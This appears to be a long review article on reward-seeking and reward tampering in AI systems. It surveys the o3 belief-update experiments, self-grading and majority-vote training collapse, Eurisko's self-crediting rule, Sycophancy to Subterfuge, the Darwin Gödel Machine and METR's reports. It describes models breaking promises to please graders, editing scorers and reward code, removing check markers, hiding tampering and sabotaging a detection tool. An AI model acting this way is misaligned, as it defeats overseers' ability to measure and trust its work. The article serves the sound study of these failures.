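Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might learn the way brains do, raised a different objection in 2025. He argued that Turner's account fits a system that acts on reinforced habits, but not a planning agent that has learned to predict reward. Suppose such an agent has received reward several times, always just after a person pressed a button. It may learn that button presses lead to reward and therefore favor a plan to seize the button, even though it has never tried to do so.

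What such an agent pursues depends on what its reward estimate tracks. If the estimate tracks the button, the agent will guard the button and may ignore a memory cell later in the reward process. It is unclear how far this argument applies to today's language models, because policy-gradient training doesn't give them a separate reward predictor to plan with. They can write out a plan and estimate how it would score, but whether they act on that estimate depends on what training has reinforced.

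The accounts predict different behavior when a model learns that its grader rewards something other than what its developers want. A model with reinforced habits should mostly behave as before. A model that plays the training game should switch to whatever the grader rewards, and so should a planner whose estimate of reward includes the new information. Normal training can't reveal the difference, because a model that aims at the task and one that aims at the score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

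### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such a conflict on purpose. They used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

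The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them further on fictional documents, a technique called *synthetic document finetuning*. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models can recognise that as a test. One model in the study chose what users wanted and explained that graders would reward this choice. For each fictional preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what the grader or some other authority wanted but not how AI models responded, so the model under study had no behaviour to copy.

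The first version of the experiment failed because it could not clearly distinguish a model trying to please OpenAI's leadership from one trying to please European regulators. The researchers had trained a test model to please OpenAI's leadership, and gave it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must agree with European law, and adopted the style.

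The final version therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotation marks in computer code and that users want single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the gap

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the rate at which the model uses feature $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's. If 90% of programs have double quotes in the first copy and 20% in the second, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds first, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

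The experiment used three coding style choices with no right answer and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law as a control. Each combination of two authorities, a style choice and a direction needed its own trained copy of the model, for a total of 36 copies per checkpoint and 144 in all.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each of which they had trained to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, showed an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over users on one of the styles. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, which started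 from a model that already favoured the grader. That is reasonable, but it also means that a positive gap alone doesn't prove that a model mainly tries to please its grader.

The change over o3's training is better evidence. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

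Højmark and colleagues tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. They gave some copies of the model documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and gave other copies documents with the two preferences swapped.

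| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so that figure alone could reflect behavior it already had. The fall to 9% is harder to explain that way, because those copies had learned that their own developers preferred a finished task. Some of the fall may come from reading so much about honesty, which seems to have lowered both figures for the early checkpoint. A similar difference between the early and late checkpoints appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

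In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late model recalls that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then considers whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task is impossible, concludes that the unit tests would fail, and makes a promise it intends to break. Turner's robot, which has information about its button but isn't motivated by it, would have no reason to go through these steps.

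### How far the evidence reaches

The o3 result comes from one training run without safety training, so it doesn't show what the released model would do. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested and warn that some unnoticed feature of the documents might favour one authority. The models also recalled the documents poorly in some settings, which could have hidden reward-seeking. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing or remembering documents, and concluded that neither this nor several other alternatives explained the trend.

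The later models were not obviously more open about their graders. In separate tests that gave models a chance to target the grader, the two checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned explicitly about it in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. Reasoning about graders may already have been common early in the training run and may have influenced behaviour more later on.

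vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3 using the same method and did not see the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The work was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, including its training. Still, the claim needs tests of this kind, and the result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this type is enough to produce the effect.

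Højmark and colleagues found larger gaps in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model more responsive to its grader in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

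Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal activity that distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation played a part in choosing actions.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, goes further and says that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, meaning they tend to end up that way. Meinke, who also worked on the o3 study, points to an incident in which models broke into the company Hugging Face's systems. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke's explanation is that the models worked it out in pursuit of a high score. If so, a low starting rate for a particular action offers less protection than the two-action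 calculation suggests. But the explanation depends on an interpretation of the models' motives, and a model that was only trying to finish its task might have done the same. "Convergently" also seems too strong for language models as a whole, because Olmo 3 is a counterexample.

### Why varied training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, call their framework *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. They tested it on several training set-ups.

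The two-action calculation is a simple example of such a pressure. There, $p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward is the covariance between tampering and reward, and the same formula applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Suppose 20% of answers involve reasoning about the grader, and they average a score of 0.7 while the rest average 0.6. The pressure is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. It would be just as large if reasoning about the grader had no effect on the score and only tended to occur in longer, more careful answers. A developer needs to know which is true, because fixing the grader would help only if reasoning about it caused the higher scores.

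The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, and seeking reward is one of them. As a made-up example, suppose that each environment has a habit suited to it, which starts out 100,000 times as influential as the general strategy of working out what will score well. Each reinforcement doubles a strategy's influence, and the developers have enough computing power for 20 reinforcements. In a single environment, both strategies double 20 times and the habit keeps its lead. If the developers spread the 20 over ten environments, each habit doubles only twice, while the general strategy still doubles 20 times because it works in every environment. It ends up about 2.6 times as influential as any habit. With five environments, the habits would still be slightly ahead.

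*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model. Reward-seeking can start out much rarer than the alternative and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. When reward-seeking's initial frequency and the variety of the training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* also finds that training can suppress strategies that give correct answers but are less general.

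The doubling example favours the general strategy by assuming that something so rare appears in time to be reinforced in every environment. A more basic difficulty is that working out what the developers intend, and doing it, is as general a strategy as seeking reward. Varied training therefore works against narrow habits, but it favours reward-seeking over honest effort only where the grader makes mistakes or where the model finds the grader easier to predict than the people behind it. Cotra's argument addresses why training would favour reward-seeking over honest effort. It also suggests that varied training might be much safer with accurate graders than with careless ones, which neither the o3 study nor the Olmo replication was designed to test.

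### From pleasing a grader to changing a reward

A model can aim for a good score without aiming to interfere with the process that produces it. Meinke gives the example of a model that sees how to make the unit tests pass without solving the problem, predicts that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly. This model is seeking reward and behaving as intended. A system can also exploit its reward without knowing that a reward exists, as the boat that circled for points did.

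In the honesty experiment, the late o3 checkpoint broke a promise in order to satisfy its grader, but it didn't tamper with the grader. Whether it would have changed its own score if it had an easy way to do so depends on what it counts as success. A model that seeks the grader's favourable judgement of its work gains nothing by forging the record, but one that seeks a high recorded number, like the hedonistic agent, might well forge it. Both would use single quotation marks if they expected the grader to favour that style, so Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish the two.

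The measure also doesn't show why a model seeks approval. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include models that please the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their own goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A model trying to preserve its goals could have a reason to tamper with its reward even if it didn't care about high scores. Under GRPO, reward doesn't change the model when every answer gets the same score, so fixing all the scores at zero would protect the model's goals about as well as fixing them at the maximum.

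o3's motive is unknown. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* recalls that people who saw the late model's reasoning often concluded that it just wanted reward in its current episode, and found this reassuring. The commenter thinks the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is". OpenAI's account describes reasoning about tests and training so elaborate that researchers had trouble establishing whether the model believed it was being evaluated.

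Researchers could partly settle whether a model seeks reward by teaching two copies of it different beliefs about training. One copy would learn that training uses any score in the log, including a forged one. The other would learn that developers detect forged scores and discard them without penalty. Both copies would then do a task in which they could edit the log. If only the first copy edited it, the model would be tampering for the score. If both edited it equally often, habit would be the likelier explanation.

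## Language models whose own grades are their reward

A model can raise its score without forging it if its developers use its own judgement as the reward. Developers do this because human checking is expensive and nobody has an answer key for problems that the best experts can't solve. Some ask the model to grade its own work. Others calculate the reward from how often its answers agree with each other, or from how confident it is in them.

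### Grades that the model writes

Africa and Ting ran the closest direct test of short-circuiting in language models. They start with a lemma about an agent that can always take some action that secures the highest reward, 1, while honest work earns at most $r$ per step, with $r$ below 1. After one honest step, the best the agent can do is to manipulate its reward from then on. Comparing that with manipulating from the start gives

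$$Q_{\text{manipulate}} - Q_{\text{honest}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r$$

So manipulation is better by at least $1-r$ in every state. If $r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, manipulating at every step gives a total discounted reward of 10, and taking one honest step first lowers this to 9.2. Unlike the cleaning program's edit, this manipulation raises the reward immediately, so even an agent that values only immediate reward prefers it.

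To apply the lemma to a language model, Africa and Ting treat each action as an answer plus a grade between 0 and 1, and make the grade the reward. The model can then always get the highest reward by giving itself a 1. A perfect summary and a page of gibberish get the same reward if the model gives both a 1, so the lemma predicts inflated grades but not the quality of the work. It also describes the best policy, which training may not find.

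Africa and Ting trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each task. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any extra grade inflation under selfgrade must come from the reward, not from self-assessment alone.

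When Llama's grade was its reward on the summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade.

The 0.55 shows that the model overrated its summaries even without an incentive to do so. If its accuracy in the honest condition was also about 0.20, its average grade there was about 0.75. On that assumption, making the grade the reward raised grades by only about 0.2, and worse summaries account for most of the remaining increase in inflation. Accuracy on this task is a ROUGE score, which measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary can score low. Some of the 0.55 may therefore reflect the strictness of the measure.

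It is less clear why the summaries got worse, since the reward did not penalise good ones. One possible reason is that the same weights produce the summaries and the grades, so updates that raised the grades could have damaged the summaries. Nothing in the reward would have corrected the damage.

On film reviews, inflation under selfgrade was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task lowers the expected reward for honest work, which makes a guaranteed reward of 1 more attractive. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat task success and grade inflation as additive sources of reward. But a correct answer earned nothing extra in this condition unless the model gave it a higher grade, so Mistral may just have kept an ability that training did not penalize.

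The two models are small, and they can tamper simply by writing a high number when prompted for a grade. The experimenters had already connected that number to the reward, much as Olds and Milner had connected the lever to the rat's brain. The result shows that training can teach a model to exploit such a connection. A larger model might not inflate its grades, or might do so more subtly, and the experiment doesn't test whether any model would look for a connection that nobody had pointed out.

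### Grades that only rank answers

An earlier method used self-assigned grades with much better results. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each instruction and grade each one out of 5 against written criteria. They paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest, and discarded the pair if the grades were equal. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and repeated the process with the improved model.

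A model gains nothing here by giving all its answers the top grade, because answers with equal grades produce no training data. The DPO step also reinforces only the model's answers, not the grades it writes, whereas Africa and Ting's procedure reinforces both together. The model can still learn to write the kinds of answers it grades too highly.

Over three successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also got better at grading, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But the average length of its answers more than doubled, and judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so length may account for some of the rise in win rate. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

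Later work found that the method teaches the model less as training continues. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated it with Llama 3.1-8B and had another model score the answers. Over four rounds, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers, so it learns less as they become more alike. Wang and colleagues restored the contrast by taking rejected answers from the original model whenever those scored lower, and some preferred answers from a temporary version that had been trained further. The resulting model won 29.4% of comparisons on a standard instruction-following test, against 19.7% for the original method with similar computing power.

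Developers can also reward a self-assigned grade only when it is accurate. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to rate it correct even when a separate verifier model easily identified flaws. They gave the verifier's score for the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward. The other 0.24 depended on how closely the model's own score matched the verifier's and whether its criticisms of the proof were sound. A model that gives a worthless proof full marks receives 0, while one that scores it accurately and correctly explains the flaws receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

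After this training, the proofs that the model rated highest also got above-average scores from the verifier, so the model's self-assessments were informative. The problem partly moved to the verifier, which could earn full reward in its own training by predicting the right score while inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the faults existed.

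### Rewards for agreement and confidence

Many recent methods don't use a written grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, attempt each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched it and 0 to the rest. Early in training, this worked about as well as using the true answers. At its peak, the model was roughly twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training.

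A vote can raise accuracy without adding any information about which answers are right. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the model gives the first with probability $p$, and three attempts vote. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push that training exerts towards the first answer:

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so training moves a 60% tendency towards 100% and a 40% tendency towards 0. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on seven problems and 40% of the time on three. Its average accuracy rises from 54% to 70% once it has settled on its majority answers. With seven problems at 40% and three at 60%, the same process lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%.

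He, Zuo and colleagues call this effect sharpening in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). They prove that if the most common answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the model's most likely answer and points out that the result is reward hacking whenever that answer is wrong.

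He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. Training changed whether its preferred answer was correct on only three problems. On the other 22, the model just became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong.

But sharpening can't fully explain the early gains. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet the model improved on other problems. It may have started giving its most common answer more often on problems where that answer was right. They also cite the explanation that early gains come from learning the required answer format, which would help even if every answer in training was wrong.

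Some of these methods score a single response by how confident the model is in it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, describes a training loop in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. He and colleagues compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence. All five made accuracy rise and then fall, but the models failed in different ways.

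Multiplying the probabilities of all the words favoured very short answers. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer scores about 0.35 and a hundred-word answer about 0.00003. Averaging the model's uncertainty over all its words favoured long answers, because the model could lower the average by adding predictable text. Suppose 50 words of reasoning have an average uncertainty of 1. Adding 450 words of repetition, with an uncertainty near 0, brings the average down to about 0.1. The models trained on such averages filled their answers with repetition.

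### How every problem gets the same answer

Shafayat and colleagues' largest training set was DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then dropped, while the reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer 1.

A model that answers 1 to every problem earns full reward, because all 32 of its attempts at each problem agree. This is much easier to learn than solving every problem reliably, which earns the same reward. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Each wrong majority answer makes the next one more likely to be wrong, because the model learns from the majority answer and then generates the next set of answers.

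Sharpening alone doesn't explain why the answers to different problems become the same, because a model that settled on a separate answer for each problem would get just as much reward. He and colleagues found that collapse depended on the number of problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on sets of different sizes taken from DAPO. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, even though it saw each problem fewer times.

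Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set of problems quickly settles on an answer to each one, then has nothing more to learn because every attempt gets the same score. A steady supply of new problems would instead reward a rule that produces agreement on all of them. According to He and colleagues, a model trained on a small set also changes less overall. After 600 updates, their model had moved about half as far from its starting point when trained on 32 problems as when trained on 512.

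Ding turns this into a precise model. Imagine $N$ problems with two possible answers each, half of them leaning each way. The model's leaning on problem $i$, measured as log-odds, is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ is a general bias towards one answer, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that bias's effect. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training, but the votes on every problem train $v$. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, and the shared bias has longer to grow.

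A small bias towards the first answer makes the model more consistent on problems where it already leans that way and less consistent on the others. While the model is still uncertain about most problems, this means that training on the first group strengthens the bias more and training on the second group counteracts it less, so the bias grows. Once the model's answers are nearly settled, training on the first group has little further effect and training on the second counteracts the bias more strongly, so the bias shrinks. With three votes, the bias stops growing and starts shrinking when the model gives its preferred answer about 79% of the time.

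Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

where $F_0$ is the push from a three-way vote at the start and $F^*$ is its value at the changeover. The 2.6 comes from simulations. If the model starts out giving its preferred answer 62% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the formula gives about 500 problems, and Ding's simulations put the threshold at 536. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers the formula's figure to about 125. A model that starts above 79% on every problem should never collapse, however many problems it trains on.

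Ding then trained a small neural network, without labels, to pick which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. An ordinary version often collapsed to one answer, and more often when there were more problems. In another version, swapping the two groups always reversed the network's answer, so it could not have a general bias toward one answer. It collapsed only after Ding added a bias back in.

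This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause the collapse, at least in a tiny network with two possible answers. The formula is less reliable as a safety limit. Predictions made from the network before training were on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, and most of the errors underestimated the risk of collapse. In one set of 42 runs, the theory predicted no collapse because almost no problems were uncertain at the start, but 17 runs collapsed.

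### What delays the collapse

He et al. adjusted the training settings for each of their five rewards and found that nearly all settings ended in decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The starting model mattered more. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, but a Qwen model that had already learned from worked examples kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, so measuring how soon models collapse in short runs may be a way to choose between them with little compute.

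Developers can also stop training early. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on every test set, so the true answers to 1% of the training problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. Developers can pick those problems without true answers by choosing the ones where the votes already agree most. But agreement on them soon reached about 90%, which left the model little to learn, and Shafayat and colleagues say the model could still collapse with longer training.

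A more fundamental change is to take the votes once, from the original model, and use the majority answers as the answer key throughout training. This made training much more stable, with about the same accuracy as repeated voting. With a fixed key, a model that always answers 1 earns reward only on problems where the original model's majority answer was 1. The key still contains the original model's mistakes, but training can't add more.

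*When Self-Belief Misleads* found that performance remained stable when the researchers left wrong majority answers out of training. They needed the true answers to do this, so the experiment does more to explain the instability than to show how to prevent it.

Several newer methods are designed to make the vote more trustworthy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one that steps in when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, and another that checks agreement across reworded questions and uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. The slow teacher should delay a runaway change, but a model that answers 1 to everything would still pass the agreement check. The survey notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) instead takes the reward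 from a model of a different family, so a mistake that the first model makes consistently no longer earns reward automatically, though it still could if both models made the same mistake.

Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. With a large enough bonus, the network stopped giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance, and its answers followed some other pattern unrelated to the sums. Preventing one degenerate solution was not enough, because any pattern the network could follow consistently earned just as high a reward.

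An easy check can work better than a vote. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether each solution was correct. These judgements became less accurate after about 200 updates, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. He and colleagues treat this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is correct. That seems generous, since the model still gives the verdict, and the base models' accuracy in judging solutions settled only somewhat above 50%. One of those base models learned successfully with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

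### Choosing a grade or merely determining it

In Africa and Ting's selfgrade condition, the model can write a 1 after any answer and receive a reward of 1. When a majority vote determines the reward, no single attempt can set its own. If 31 attempts answer 7 and one answers 1, the attempt that answered 1 receives no reward. The model's answers still determine the reward, but only because training gradually changes how all the attempts tend to answer.

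This makes voting closer to reward gaming than to tampering, since the program that counts the votes works as written and receives real answers. But the votes also produce the answer key, so each update changes the rule that will score later answers. This resembles what Everitt and Hutter call tampering, which includes corrupting the training of a reward function. If the key is fixed in advance, updates can't change the scoring rule, and only ordinary gaming is left.

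Neither kind of result is enough to show that a model seeks reward. Ding's network still collapsed, though it could only choose between two answers about digits and had no concept of a vote or a score. In Africa and Ting's experiment, training could have reinforced a habit of writing 1 without any aim behind it.

A more capable model that understood how the vote worked could still aim for agreement by picking an obvious answer, such as 0 or 1, that it expected its other attempts to pick too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples that look like this. After 846 updates with a majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, and again answered 0. Both attempts earned full reward.

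The model could still do the work, so the collapse had changed its reported answers more than its ability to solve problems. It may have been ignoring its own result to match the other attempts, but the evidence fits equally well with a habit of ending every answer with 0. If the model was trying to match the other attempts, it should switch to 5 when told that they all answered 5, whereas a habit would keep producing 0.

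## AI systems that alter the code or records that score them

Programming agents often work on the same computer as the tests that score them, so an agent with ordinary permission to edit files may be able to edit its score. Investigators can read the edited files afterwards, so tampering is easier to document here than in a model rewarded according to its own judgment, and one well-documented case is more than forty years old.

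### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

Eurisko was a program that looked for new ideas by applying rules of thumb called heuristics. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the heuristics were also data, so the program could examine, copy and change them. Each had a score between 0 and 1,000, called its Worth, that reflected how useful it had been, and Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, other things being equal. The program also recorded who or what had created each concept. At first every entry was Lenat's name, but more and more entries named a heuristic as the program worked, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*.

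One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made the rule so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture got a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

H59 falsified a record used to calculate Worth but left the calculation itself unchanged, so this was input tampering. Nobody had asked for such a rule. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards in it, so he eventually moved some code out of their reach.

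Eurisko also exploited the rules of Traveller, a wargame with several hundred pages of rules. Lenat used it to design fleets, which won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on as before. The organisers changed the rules after the first tournament, which stopped some of these tricks. But a better definition of a valuable discovery would not have stopped H59, because it would still have claimed a share of the credit for every discovery that met the definition.

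### From flattery to editing a reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a language model that had learned minor forms of dishonesty would go on to edit its own reward. The researchers trained the model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. Early environments rewarded it for flattery and for echoing a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last environment, which they used only as a test, the model could read and edit code that appeared to calculate its reward.

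The model that had gone through the whole series edited the reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also took steps to avoid detection. A control model trained only to be helpful never edited the reward in 100,000 attempts. At the first model's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 137 cases, so luck does not explain the difference.

In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, a model tampered with its own reward function without being told to. It did so in only about one of every 730 attempts, after training that had rewarded cheating at every earlier stage. When the researchers retrained the model to stop the milder cheating, it tampered less often but did not stop. The experiment shows that a model can progress from flattery to tampering without being trained to tamper, but it does not establish how often ordinary training would lead to this.

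### A check that lost its markers

*Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a programming agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on test scores instead of proofs. The system keeps an archive of the agents it has generated and creates new ones from them in a branching tree, so it can explore several lines of development at once (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

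In one experiment, researchers tried to stop an agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used. Their software inserted special markers into the log whenever a real tool ran, and a checking program looked for the same markers in the model's own text. If the markers appeared there, the model was imitating a tool's output.

One version of the agent, number 114 in the tree, scored highly on this check without solving the problem. The agent's instructions said not to change the markers, but in the modification that led to this version, it removed the code that logged them, so the check had nothing to detect.

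This too was input tampering, but it is much less clear whether the agent was trying to defeat the check. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format. An agent that was only tidying up its logs could have made the same edit. The archive would still have recorded a high score for that version, because the score depended only on whether the markers were missing.

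Versions that defeated the measure appeared more often when the researchers left the checking functions visible. An earlier version, number 96, had somewhat reduced the false claims without defeating the measure, so the task was at least partly achievable.

### o3 and its scoring code

By mid-2025, evaluators were finding tampering in routine tests of released models. The organisation METR tests how well AI models can do software development and AI research on their own. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases from several developers' models, most of them involving OpenAI's o3.

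In one test, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it, and disabled part of the timing. In another test, o3 changed the scorer's comparison so that any output counted as equal to the right answer. In a third, which involved programming contests, it replaced the function that evaluated solutions with one that always reported success.

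Taking the stored answer is closer to gaming because the scorer still works as written. Disabling the timing falsifies a measurement, and the changes to the comparison and the evaluator alter the reward function itself.

METR found reward hacking of all kinds in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of around 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, and METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and also prompted the model to consider bypassing it. This explanation fits the Darwin Gödel Machine result, though METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder and used different supporting software.

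The true rates could be higher. METR searched one set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. The two searches found five cases, but only two turned up in both. Some of the cases were also debatable. In one programming task, the agent often assumed wrongly that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, even though the code had no answers to find, because training might have taught the habit.

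Nobody had prompted o3 to cheat, and its scores on these tests were not used to train it. METR's explanation is that the model had learned during training to cheat for reward and did the same in similar settings.

The model also often knew that its plan was not what people wanted. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted. Knowing that a plan was unwanted distinguishes o3 from the boat that circled for points, but it does not settle whether o3 wanted the score, since a person can also continue a habit they know is unwelcome. METR paid human programmers for high scores on its tasks and knew of only one similar case of cheating among them, though they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

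### Cheating that spreads in training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else changes when a model learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat on these tasks. Some of its methods count as tampering because they falsified the test result, for instance by ending the test program early with a signal that meant success.

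As the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests that had nothing to do with scores. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the bad behaviour persisted in some programming work. (The study also tested remedies, and one of them left the cheating in place while preventing most of the wider change.)

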